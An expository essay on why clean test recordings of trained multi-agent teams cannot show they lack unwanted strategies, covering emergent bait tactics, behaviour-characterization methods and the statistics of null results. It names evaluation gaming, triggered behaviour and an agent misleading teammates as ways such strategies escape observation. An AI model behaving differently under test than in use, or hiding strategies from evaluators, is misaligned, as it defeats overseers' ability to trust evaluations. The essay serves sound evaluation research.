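# Whether observing a trained agent team can show that it has no unwanted strategies

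## Agent teams, their strategies and the inference at issue

An agent team is a group of agents that act in the same environment at the same time. The agents may be small trained controllers, such as the software that flies each drone in a simulated swarm, or language models working on a common task. Many teams learn by trial and error, and they regularly settle on ways of working together that no programmer wrote. To find out what a team has learned, engineers record many trials and look for patterns in the recordings. Sometimes they find a strategy that they would have forbidden. Often they find none, and then someone has to decide how strongly that result supports the conclusion that the team has no such strategy.

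### How a team learns

Most of these teams are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and shifts toward the actions that scored higher. Training changes each agent's policy, the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in data such as positions and speeds and outputs an action such as a left turn. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes the cycle for a cooperative team, in which all agents act at the same moment, the environment changes, and they all receive one joint reward.

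A shared reward depends on the group's result. This makes learning harder, because the score alone is not enough to identify which agent was responsible for it. It also means training can favor an action that destroys the agent taking it, if its teammates then do better.

Once trained, the agents act on much less information than the training algorithm had. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II that researchers use to compare training methods, the learning algorithm has access to the whole battlefield and every agent's history, while each finished policy uses only its own agent's history. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) lays out the formal version, in which training produces a joint policy made up of one policy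 per agent, each depending only on local observations. The finished team therefore has no central controller and no stored plan that an inspector could read. Any coordination comes from how the separate policies fit together.

### Strategies that nobody specified

A strategy is a recurring pattern of joint behavior that serves some purpose. The reward defines what counts as success but not how the team should achieve it, so training keeps any pattern that increases the reward.

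On one of the StarCraft maps, called corridor, six strong units face 24 weaker ones. The benchmark's designers expected a winning team to hold a narrow passage, where the enemy's greater numbers matter less. Avalos, Reymond and colleagues trained a team that won about 90 percent of its battles there with a different strategy (*Local Advantage Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dec-POMDPs*, 2021). One unit lures part of the enemy force to a remote spot and dies there while the other five fight the rest. The survivors then beat the few enemies that come back for them, partly recover their shields, and attack the remaining enemies. The reward was based on damage, kills and victory, with no term for baiting and no penalty for losing a unit.

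Avalos and colleagues credit a feature of their own method, which lets a dead agent benefit during training from the rewards that survivors later receive. That may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, since teams trained by other methods do much the same on this map. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one or two units draw away most of the enemy and die while a stronger group hides in a corner. In *S2RL*, Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2022) show a unit that leaves its team to attract most of the 24 opponents and is, in their words, "doomed to sacrifice". Since teams trained by three different algorithms all use bait, the likelier cause is the situation, in which a small team faces a large enemy and is rewarded only for the group's result.

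Penalizing a team for its losses does not necessarily stop it from endangering one member to help another. In *DRG-MAPPO*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated air combat between two pairs of aircraft. Their reward deducts points for a destroyed aircraft, and a further penalty grows as an incoming missile gets closer. One aircraft still flew straight ahead and drew fire while its partner went around the side. The paper illustrates this tactic with a single engagement against an opponent that followed fixed rules, so it gives little evidence of how often the tactic occurs. Liu and colleagues had also built in a mechanism that assigns roles such as "leader" and "supporter", but the reward did not explicitly favor cooperative behavior.

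A team also doesn't need different kinds of agent to divide the work like this. In *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, Deka and Sycara (2020) had five attackers try to reach a fort that five guards defended with lasers. The attackers won if one of them got inside, and all five ran copies of the same network. Once the guards had learned to spread out and shoot, most of the attackers began to advance on the right and draw fire, while one hung back on the left and slipped in. Any of the five could have been the one on the left, so inspecting each attacker separately would have shown five identical policies and no designated decoy.

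An unwanted strategy is one that the team's designers or users would forbid if they knew of it, so the same maneuver can be wanted in one project and unwanted in another. *Autonomous Decision Making for UAV Cooperative Pursuit-Evasion Game with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, describes a drone that its developers trained as bait, to lure its target while staying safely ahead of it. The reward is a poor guide to whether a strategy is wanted because, as Gross and colleagues observe, reward functions rarely capture every safety requirement.

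### Why the description comes after training

If the reward leaves the method open, designers cannot infer the strategy from the reward or the final score. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained three agents 50 separate times on a task in which each agent earns reward by climbing any of three equally distant hills. Two of the trainings ended with similar total rewards but visibly different behavior. Only one of the three agents acted the same way in both.

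Avalos and colleagues found something similar on a StarCraft map with evenly matched sides. Their algorithm produced a team that fought head-on in some training runs and a team that used bait in others. They noticed this only because a puzzling result led them to look at what the teams were doing. Their method had won 87 percent of battles on a map where two rival methods won 97 percent, yet it beat those rivals on the harder version.

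Behavioral characterization means systematically describing a trained team's roles and strategies from its recorded behavior. A run is one complete trial of the team from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. The methods range from watching replays to using algorithms that sort thousands of trajectories into clusters.

### Twelve drones

This section uses the invented example of a team of twelve search drones. The example is plausible, since a public U.S. Air Force solicitation seeks planning software for swarms of 200 drones that can operate without central control. That solicitation motivated *UC-PSRO* (2026).

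The twelve drones search a defended stretch of coast. Their shared reward is one point for each square kilometer searched, minus ten points for each drone lost. The defenders usually send up fewer than twelve interceptors, and the drones fly around them. Suppose the interceptors outnumber the drones. If the drones search as usual, they lose four drones and cover 50 square kilometers, which earns 50 − 40 = 10 points. If one drone flies straight into the defenses, the interceptors converge on it and the other eleven drones cover 90 square kilometers, which earns 90 − 10 = 80 points. Training therefore favors sacrificing a drone. The operators never asked for this strategy and may have good reason to forbid it. For example, the lost drone could come down on a village, or the defenders could take its approach for an attack.

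An analyst can see the strategy only by plotting the tracks of all twelve drones and the interceptors on the same timeline. One drone goes in, the interceptors turn, and the other eleven move through the gap. Viewed alone, the bait drone's track looks like a navigation fault or bad luck, and the other drones' tracks look like searching. A different drone may be the bait from run to run.

The team also uses bait only in some situations. Against eight interceptors it just searches, so an analyst could watch a thousand recordings of that situation and never see bait used. Even a strategy that a team uses often is missing from some episodes. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) reports that trained defenders concentrated on one lane against a single dangerous attacker in 81.4 percent of episodes, so nearly one episode in five would not show this strategy.

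### Not seen, rare, absent

A null result is a characterization that reports no unwanted strategy. Readers of such a report can take any of these claims away from it, and they often slide from one to another without noticing:

1. Not seen: no unwanted strategy turned up in these runs.
2. Rare: the team seldom or never uses one in situations like those tested.
3. Absent: the team does not have one.

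A report that no unwanted strategy was seen covers only a finite set of past recordings and what an analyst noticed in them, so it depends on the analyst as well as the team. The detection rate of a characterization is the probability that it reports an unwanted strategy if the team has one. If that rate is low, a null result is likely whether or not the team has an unwanted strategy, so it is only weak evidence that the team has none.

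Calling a strategy "rare" is a claim about how often it occurs, both in the recorded runs and in further runs of the same kind. An analyst who has not seen a strategy can infer statistically that it is rare, given enough runs (the number can be calculated) and a fair way of choosing them. Calling it "absent" is a claim about every situation the team could get into, including those nobody thought to test. Suppose the drone team never baits when there are eight interceptors but does in some other situation, and every test used eight. Baiting is then rare in runs like those tested, where its frequency is exactly zero, but it is not absent from the team's strategies. A million more runs with eight interceptors would not reveal it.

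A team has a strategy, even one it is not using, if some situation that could arise in its intended use would bring the strategy out. This is possible because a policy specifies a response to any observation, including those that never came up in training or testing. The drones' response to fifteen interceptors, for example, is already fixed in their networks before they take off, at least as a set of probabilities. If interceptors can never outnumber the drones in the intended use, the team lacks, for practical purposes, any strategy that appears only when they do. It would gain that strategy without retraining if someone deployed it where interceptors could outnumber it. Many policies also choose partly at random, so a drone will occasionally fly into the defenses by accident. To count as a strategy, the behavior must recur when the situation recurs, and it must serve an end.

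Computer scientists met this problem long before learned policies existed. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's often-repeated conclusion is that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) treats a program as the design of every computation it could produce. In much the same sense, a joint policy contains strategies that no run has yet displayed.

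The remark is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, someone can try them all and prove that it has no bugs. This exception is of little help for agent teams, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the drones' search area is divided into 1,000 cells, twelve drones can occupy them in 10^36 ways, or more than 10^27 if the drones are interchangeable, without counting the possible positions of interceptors.

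Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. A programmer can structure a program so that its correctness is provable, and reasoning then covers the cases that testing cannot reach. A trained team offers much less to reason about. Nobody designed its networks to be readable, and Gross and colleagues note that the networks hide the details that drive the agents' decisions. An analyst who has only trajectories must still treat the team as a black box. Finding bait in one trajectory refutes "absent", but finding none in many trajectories does not prove it.

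The step from "not seen" to "absent" can fail in four ways:

- Untested situations: the tests may have low scenario coverage, which is the share of the relevant situations, by some stated measure, that they have tried.
- Rare or triggered behavior: the strategy may show up in only a tiny fraction of runs, or it may depend on a trigger, a condition that must hold before the team carries it out.
- Larger scale in use: the team may operate with more agents than it had in the tests, and learned strategies can vary with team size, as in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where small groups of pursuers tended to split up and a group of eight formed a circle and ambushed its target.
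- Evaluation gaming: the team's behavior may differ between test and use in a way that makes the test result misleading, whether or not anything like intent lies behind the difference.

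## How researchers describe the strategies a trained team has learned

When an analyst finds no unwanted strategies, the strength of that evidence depends on how they turned recorded runs into a description of the team's strategies. Every method requires someone to choose what to measure, and that choice limits what the analysis can find. Most of the methods date from 2018 to 2023, and newer studies have extended them, most recently to teams of language models.

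### Counting chosen events

In the simplest method, a researcher decides which events matter and a program counts them in every run. The counts can then be compared between teams or over the course of training. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) tracked how often the players passed and over what range. Omidshafiei and colleagues give this as an example of statistics that depend on human experts to define the relevant skills.

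Counts of behaviors are easy to collect, and anyone can check them. But they cover only the behaviors on the list, so a team that had learned to trip its opponents could still have ordinary passing statistics.

### What happened in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two small teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders earn a point if all of them are out of sight and lose a point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers' reward is the reverse. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they get no reward for doing so.

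At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders countered this by taking the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last strategy, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers started bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing onto the box, and riding it to the fort. The researchers called this "box surfing". It works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground, so if it grabs the box it is standing on and pushes, the box moves too. The hiders eventually responded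 by locking all the boxes before they built their fort.

Baker and colleagues report other exploits besides surfing. Some hiders left the arena while shielding themselves with boxes, and some agents took advantage of inaccuracies in the simulated physics. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in, although the researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

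Researchers could not have detected surfing from the reward. Omidshafiei and colleagues point out that the reward curve stayed smooth through large changes in behavior. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, but surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement after the preparation phase. Seekers pushing boxes around for no reason could produce the same increase. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such statistics are ambiguous, since total movement doesn't show the direction in which an agent moved something.

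According to Omidshafiei and colleagues, people found the exploits by inspecting trajectories, which means looking at what the agents were doing. That worked here because surfing is easy to recognize and was common enough at that stage of training to be seen. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of observation to become intractable as environments grow.

They also judged that this environment would probably not produce more than the six strategies they had found. They may be right, but they did not measure whether they had missed any, and they had already been wrong once, when they expected the fourth strategy to be the last.

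### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Clustering is meant to remove the need for a list of strategies. An algorithm groups similar stretches of behavior, and people then examine and name each group. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* with agents that had learned capture the flag, in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags.

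An algorithm inspired by models of mouse behavior sorted short sequences of capture-the-flag play into clusters and counted how often each cluster occurred per game. In one cluster, "opponent base camping", an agent waits in the other team's base for the flag to reappear. In another, an agent follows a teammate who has the flag, a behavior the agents learned and then abandoned midway through training.

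Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether a simple statistical model could answer 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", from the activity inside an agent's neural network at each moment. The model scored 91 percent on whether both flags were lying away from their bases, on a scale where guessing gives 50. They also plotted the activity on a two-dimensional map that places similar patterns of activity close together. Patterns from the same kind of game situation formed visible patches.

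The main evidence that the behavioral clusters are real is that they make sense, since several match tactics that human players use. This evidence favors tactics that people already know, and it does not help estimate how many tactics the algorithm failed to separate. A high score on one of the 200 questions is evidence that the network encodes that fact, but the analysis provides no evidence about facts that the questions did not cover.

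### Describing the team and its members together

Baiting is hard to recognize from one agent's track, so a method for teams should describe joint behavior as well. Omidshafiei and colleagues designed theirs to do both. It needs only the recorded states and actions, with no access to the reward or the agents' networks, and it works as follows:

1. A neural network compresses each run into a short list of numbers for the team (the joint code) and another for each agent (the local codes).
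2. A second network tries to reproduce each agent's actions from the current state and that agent's code.
3. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the accuracy of the reproduced actions minus β times a penalty. The penalty grows when the local codes stray from what the joint code predicts, and when the joint code strays from a distribution that the model also learns. That distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, which helps the joint codes form distinct clusters.
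4. Runs with similar codes form clusters, and the analyst plots the trajectories in each cluster to see what they have in common.

On the hill-climbing task, the researchers' model reproduced actions with an error of 1.3, against 4.8 and 6.9 for two simpler models. The researchers also tested how much information the joint code retained by using it to predict how spread out the agents were at the end of a run. With five equally common categories, the prediction was right 54 percent of the time, far better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. But the code had still lost a good deal of information about something as basic as the distance between agents.

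The most relevant check used the hide-and-seek agents. Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 runs from each of four stages of training, which the original researchers had labeled as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defense. They removed the labels, mixed the runs together and clustered them. The clusters matched the labels well.

This is better evidence than clusters that only look sensible, because the answer was known in advance. But the test was easy, since each strategy supplied a quarter of the data and box surfing, the strategy that had surprised everyone, was not included. The method also puts rare strategies at a disadvantage. Training rewards accuracy averaged over all the recordings, and learning to represent a strategy that appears in only a handful of runs barely improves that average.

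### Roles that are built into the training

Some researchers make roles part of the team's design, so that they can see each agent's role while it acts. In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) train one network to turn an agent's current observation into a role, represented as a point in a three-dimensional space, and a second network to turn that point into the settings of the agent's policy. Two extra terms in the training objective tie roles to behavior. One makes it possible to infer an agent's role from its past behavior, and the other pushes any two agents to have either similar roles or clearly different behavior.

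On one StarCraft map, a team trained this way learned to sacrifice two of its units, called Zealots, against enemy units that explode on contact and damage everything nearby. The Zealots advanced one after the other to set off the explosions while their teammates kept their distance. When the first Zealot advanced, its role was far from all the others in the plot. So the method can make a sacrificial role visible, at least if the analyst plots a battle at the moment a sacrifice happens.

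Wang and colleagues support their method mainly with win rates, which were higher than those of the alternatives, and with plots of roles from selected moments. On a map with several types of unit, they also found that the learned measure of dissimilarity was about 0.96 between agents of different types and 0.08 between agents of the same type. The high win rates are evidence that roles help a team learn, but little evidence that the plots include every role the team can take on. The same limitation applies to the main result of a successor, *R3DM* by Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025), which increased win rates by up to 20 percent. *R3DM* also sorts agents into a fixed number of roles, so it may put an unusual role in the same category as a common one.

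A related approach measures how different the agents are from each other. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give pairs of agents the same observation and measure the distance W between the actions they would take. (More exactly, W is the distance between two probability distributions over actions.) They then average over every pair of the n agents and every observation in a test set O:

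diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)|O|) × the sum of W over all pairs and observations

In simulated five-a-side soccer, the table of distances between pairs of agents showed that one agent was very different from the rest. When Bettini and colleagues watched it play, they saw that it had become a goalkeeper.

The table was informative because the goalkeeper behaved differently most of the time. The single averaged score is much less useful for finding a rare role. A team of twelve has 66 pairs, and each agent belongs to 11 of them. If one agent differs from the others by a distance d on one observation in 500, and all the agents otherwise behave alike, the score is d × 11/66 × 1/500, or d/3,000.

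The diversity score can also be exactly zero when a team does have a decoy. The score compares the agents' policies, and agents that run identical copies of a network respond identically to the same observation, so every distance is zero. The five attackers trained by Deka and Sycara were identical in this way, but they still divided into decoys and an infiltrator because they stood in different places and therefore had different observations.

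### Roles in teams of language models

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies role discovery to language models. In each team, three agents take turns searching for documents and answering questions that require several pieces of evidence. The method summarizes the record up to each turn as 30 numbers, including how often the agent has searched, how long its messages were, and how often its searches found useful evidence. A network compresses these numbers while learning to predict the agent's next action, whether it will find evidence later, and the team's final reward. An algorithm then groups the results into clusters and discards those below a minimum size. Each remaining cluster gets one of four names: Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier or Analyst.

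The roles are meant to improve the team's answers, and on one set of questions they raised exact matches from 20 percent, for a team without roles, to 31.5 percent. To test whether the roles are stable, the researchers repeated the clustering three times on the same 323 records. Agreement between repetitions ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. To test whether the roles are meaningful, they checked whether knowing an agent's role helps predict its actions. It reduced the prediction error by about 19 percent, even after accounting for which agent it was and when it spoke.

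However, this procedure could miss an unwanted strategy at any step. The 30 numbers include the length of a message but not its content, so an agent that misled its teammates would look the same as an honest one with similar habits. The clusters came from only 64 runs, in which a rare strategy might not occur at all. If it did occur, the minimum cluster size could exclude it. If it wasn't excluded, it would still get one of four job titles, because the procedure uses no other labels. Liu, Han and colleagues were not trying to detect sabotage, so this isn't a criticism of their work. But a chart of Researchers, Analysts and Verifiers doesn't show that the team had no other roles.

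Researchers can now use language models to analyze the content of messages directly in large sets of transcripts, but someone still has to decide what to ask about it.

### Changing what an agent acts on

The methods described so far look for patterns in behavior, which alone can't establish why an agent acted as it did. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gets closer to identifying causes by building policies with a readable middle layer. Each agent first estimates concepts people can understand, such as a teammate's position or orientation, then uses those estimates to choose its action. The analyst replaces one estimate, runs the team again, and measures how much the reward falls. A large drop means the agent was relying on that concept.

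In a capture-the-flag game, one agent's performance suffered only when Grupen interfered with its estimates of the opposing attacker and its own team's flag, which identified it as a defender. Its teammate's performance suffered when Grupen interfered with its estimates of both opponents and both flags, which identified it as the attacker. The same technique distinguished teams whose members coordinated from teams whose members acted independently, and it revealed "lazy" agents that left the work to others.

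Grupen reports that these interventions reliably detect coordination, lazy agents and roles. The results are stronger evidence than a plausible-looking cluster because the analyst changes something and observes the effect. However, an inspector can apply the method only to a team that was trained with the readable layer. People also choose the concepts, and if they don't include "number of interceptors", nobody can intervene on it. The method's success at finding defenders and lazy agents doesn't guarantee that it would find a decoy.

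### A test with known strategies

The clearest attempt to validate features against a known answer comes from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) trained three pursuers and one evader, then replaced the pursuers with simple programs whose strategies they had written. They used two kinds of program, a "Chaser" that heads for the evader's current position and an "Interceptor" that heads for the nearest point where it could cut the evader off. Four scripted teams, made of different mixtures of the two, and the original trained team each played 1,000 runs against the same evader.

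The researchers divided the arena into a grid and counted how long the evader spent in each cell. Ten standard classification algorithms used only these counts to identify which team had been chasing the evader, and they were right between 96 and 99 percent of the time. In plots of the data, a coarse grid of 5 × 5 cells separated the teams better than grids of 20 × 20 or 100 × 100, which the researchers found counterintuitive.

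The features carried information about strategy, and the researchers could prove it because they knew the correct labels. The result doesn't give a detection rate for unknown strategies, because the algorithms learned from labeled examples and each team accounted for a fifth of the runs. The success of the coarse grid also suggests that the features that best distinguish common strategies may discard the details of a rare maneuver.

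Another finding from the study matters more for null results. Against the pursuers it had trained with, the evader circled at an average radius of 0.75 to 0.85, on a scale where the arena extends from −1 to 1. Against the scripted pursuers, it circled at 0.5 to 0.55, and the recordings showed two distinct patterns. An analyst with only the first 1,000 runs would have seen no trace of these behaviors, however good the features were. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a policy may contain effective behaviors that appear only when conditions differ from those in training. Of all the results in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring what a characterization missed, and the researchers obtained it only because they changed the opponents.

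### Looking for bait in one run out of 500

An analysis can miss a strategy even when it is in the recordings. Suppose an analyst has 5,000 runs of the twelve search drones, and in ten of them the interceptors outnumber the drones and one drone acts as bait. The analyst uses a procedure like the one in *ExRole*, with a fixed set of features, a minimum cluster size, and an average profile for each cluster. The runs produce 60,000 tracks, one per drone per run, and only ten of them belong to bait drones.

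The analyst's features are distance flown, average speed, area searched, distance to the nearest teammate, and whether the drone was lost. A bait drone flies a short distance, searches very little and is lost. But suppose that faults and ordinary interceptions account for another 200 lost drones, many with similar numbers. The interceptors' turn toward one drone would set bait apart, but none of the features records what the interceptors do, so the ten bait tracks don't stand out from the other losses.

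A strategy that appears in only a few tracks may not form its own cluster, even if the analyst adds the right feature, in this case the number of interceptors that turn toward each drone. The clustering algorithm, k-means, places a fixed number of centers to minimize the total squared distance between the tracks and their nearest center. Giving the ten bait tracks their own center reduces that total by about 10D², where D is their distance from the center they were assigned to before. Using that center to split an ordinary cluster of 20,000 tracks in half instead reduces the total by about 0.64 × 20,000 × σ², or roughly 12,700σ², if the cluster is bell-shaped with standard deviation σ along the direction of the split. The bait tracks therefore get their own center only if D is greater than about 36σ. Even then, a minimum cluster size of 100 would remove them.

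The ten tracks instead end up in a cluster of 20,000, where averaging hides them. If one interceptor turns toward a typical drone in this cluster and 14 turn toward a bait drone, the ten tracks raise the cluster's average from 1 to 1.0065, which nobody would notice. The team's overall statistics are no more helpful, since average losses rise only from 0.040 to 0.042 drones per run. An intervention in Grupen's style that stopped the team from baiting would lower its score by 70 points (80 − 10) in each of the ten runs, but by only 0.14 points on average over all 5,000 runs.

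The analyst could avoid the last two problems fairly easily. If the table includes the interceptors' turns, sorting the tracks by that feature puts the ten bait drones at the top, and watching those ten recordings would confirm the baiting. Looking at outliers before discarding them would also help. But the analyst has to think of recording the turns, and the people most likely to do so already suspect baiting. To measure how often unsuspecting analysts would miss the strategy, researchers have to plant it in a team and count the misses.

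## What a number of clean test runs proves

Suppose the analyst of the twelve search drones would recognize an unwanted strategy in any recording that contained one. A clean set of recordings would still only put an upper limit on how often the team uses such a strategy. A short calculation gives this limit from the number of runs.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the team uses an unwanted strategy in a single run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean record unlikely, so the record lets the analyst rule out large values of p. By convention, the analyst rules out any p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary is where

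(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, its rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

If the drones complete 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Over 10,000 missions, that allows up to about ten in which the team uses an unwanted strategy. The true number may well be zero. But a strategy that the team uses once in 10,000 runs has a 74 percent chance of never appearing in 3,000 tests, and a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 missions. To get the limit down to one expected event, the operators need three clean test runs for every mission they plan, which here means 30,000. (This is deployment scale in the sense of more missions by the same team. Adding drones changes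 the team itself, and the rule doesn't cover that.)

The limit assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs come from 30 starting situations, each repeated 100 times. If the situation determines whether the team uses bait, there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 3/30, or one mission in ten.

### Missed occurrences and missing triggers

Real analysts miss things. Suppose this one recognizes baiting in only 60 percent of the runs where it happens. The 3,000 clean reports then limit the rate of recognized baiting, 0.6p, to 1 in 1,000 runs, so the limit on p, the actual rate of baiting, is 1 in 600.

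This small correction is right only if each occurrence gives the analyst an independent 60 percent chance of noticing the strategy. In the earlier example, the analyst overlooked all ten bait tracks because the table had no column for the interceptors' turns. If 0.6 is instead the chance that the method can detect this sort of strategy at all, the analyst could process a million recordings and still have a 40 percent chance of missing the strategy in all of them.

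A trigger that never comes up in testing causes a much larger error. Say every test run had eight interceptors, but the interceptors outnumber the drones in 2 percent of missions. The team would then use bait in about 200 of 10,000 missions, 20 times the supposed limit. If the testers had drawn their situations from the same mix as the missions, about 60 of the 3,000 runs would have included the trigger, and even this analyst would almost certainly have noticed. (Testers can also search for triggers deliberately, which takes different methods.)

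### Bayes' rule for a null result

The rule of three limits how often a strategy occurs. Someone deciding whether to deploy the drones may also want to know how likely it is that the team has an unwanted strategy at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer, but it needs a starting probability, called the prior. Write π for the prior and d for the detection rate of the whole characterization. If the analyst never reports a strategy that isn't there, then after a null result

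P(team has an unwanted strategy) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

The formula implies that the higher the detection rate, the stronger the evidence a null result gives that a team has no unwanted strategy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teams have such a strategy, so the prior is 10 percent. With a detection rate of 0.5, the analyst clears 50 of those 100 teams along with the 900 that don't have one. A cleared team therefore has a 50/950 chance of having the strategy, about 5.3 percent. With a detection rate of 0.95, the analyst wrongly clears only five teams, and the chance falls to 5/905, about 0.6 percent. With a detection rate of zero, the chance stays at 10 percent.

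False alarms further weaken the evidence from a null result. If the analyst also reports a strategy in 20 percent of the teams that have none, only 720 of those 900 teams get a null result. With d = 0.5, the probability that a team with a null result still has an unwanted strategy is then 50/770, or 6.5 percent.

The prior is a judgment, and 10 percent may be too low for drones trained on a shared reward, given how readily such teams learned to use bait in StarCraft. With a prior of 50 percent, a clean result at a detection rate of 0.95 still leaves a 4.8 percent chance that the team has an unwanted strategy.

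The detection rate also varies by strategy. If the team uses a strategy in a fraction p of test runs, and the analyst has an independent 60 percent chance of recognizing each occurrence, the chance of recognizing the strategy at least once in 3,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 0.6p)³⁰⁰⁰. The table applies this formula to four possible strategies, each with a prior probability of 10 percent.

| Use of the strategy in test runs | Detection rate over 3,000 runs | Probability after a null result |
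|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.83 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.5% |
| Never, because the tests lack its trigger | 0 | 10% |

Clean test runs make it very unlikely that the team has an unwanted strategy it uses often, but they hardly change the probability that it has one it uses rarely or only when triggered. If the team does have an unwanted strategy, it is therefore probably of the kind the tests were worst at finding.

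### What very high reliability would take

Engineers who build aircraft controls had to deal with these numbers decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. Across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

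In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. With one copy running, the first failure would take about 10¹⁰ hours to appear, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate. The calculation assumes that the probability of failure per input is constant, and Butler and Finelli point out that a changing probability would require even more testing.

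Testing the parts separately and multiplying their failure rates does not get around this, because nobody can confirm by testing that the parts fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence would mean that both fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli suppose that the programs actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often. A tester could run them for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

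The shortcut is even less suitable for agent teams, because coordinated agents' actions depend on each other. An analyst who tested each drone alone and multiplied the results would rule out by assumption the joint behavior that the tests are meant to detect.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate (they model this with a particular prior), the probability of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is

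t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean tests give the drone team only a 3,000/13,000 chance, about 23 percent, of completing 10,000 missions without an unwanted strategy. A more optimistic prior raises the figure, but the observer needs grounds for it. In the simplest version of the formula, a favorable prior works like extra hours of clean testing, so an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more clean hours needs a prior worth 999,000 hours. The result also depends on the test cases being statistically representative of use.

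In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test setup and the check for failures could be trusted. They also said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testers can establish, because that depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Drone developers could probably simulate a hundred million runs, but nobody could watch them all. Software would have to characterize the runs, and it would miss any behavior that its features don't capture.

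Littlewood and Strigini also recommend treating the probability that a program is perfect separately from a limit on its failure rate. This distinguishes a program that never fails from one that rarely does. Their 1993 formula spreads probability over possible failure rates but gives none to a rate of exactly zero, so it may be too pessimistic about a team when there is good independent reason to think it has no unwanted strategy.

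### Estimating the chance of something new

The rule of three uses only the fact that none of the recordings contained the event. The recordings also show how varied the team's behavior is. If an analyst was still finding new maneuvers at the end of the test, the team probably has more that were not recorded.

Good-Turing estimation uses the runs already observed to estimate the probability that the next run will be of a kind not yet seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). The analyst sorts n runs into kinds, counts the kinds that occurred exactly once, and divides that count by n. This works because, if any one run is set aside, its kind is missing from the remaining runs only if that kind occurred exactly once. The fraction of such runs therefore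 estimates how often a new run will be of an unseen kind.

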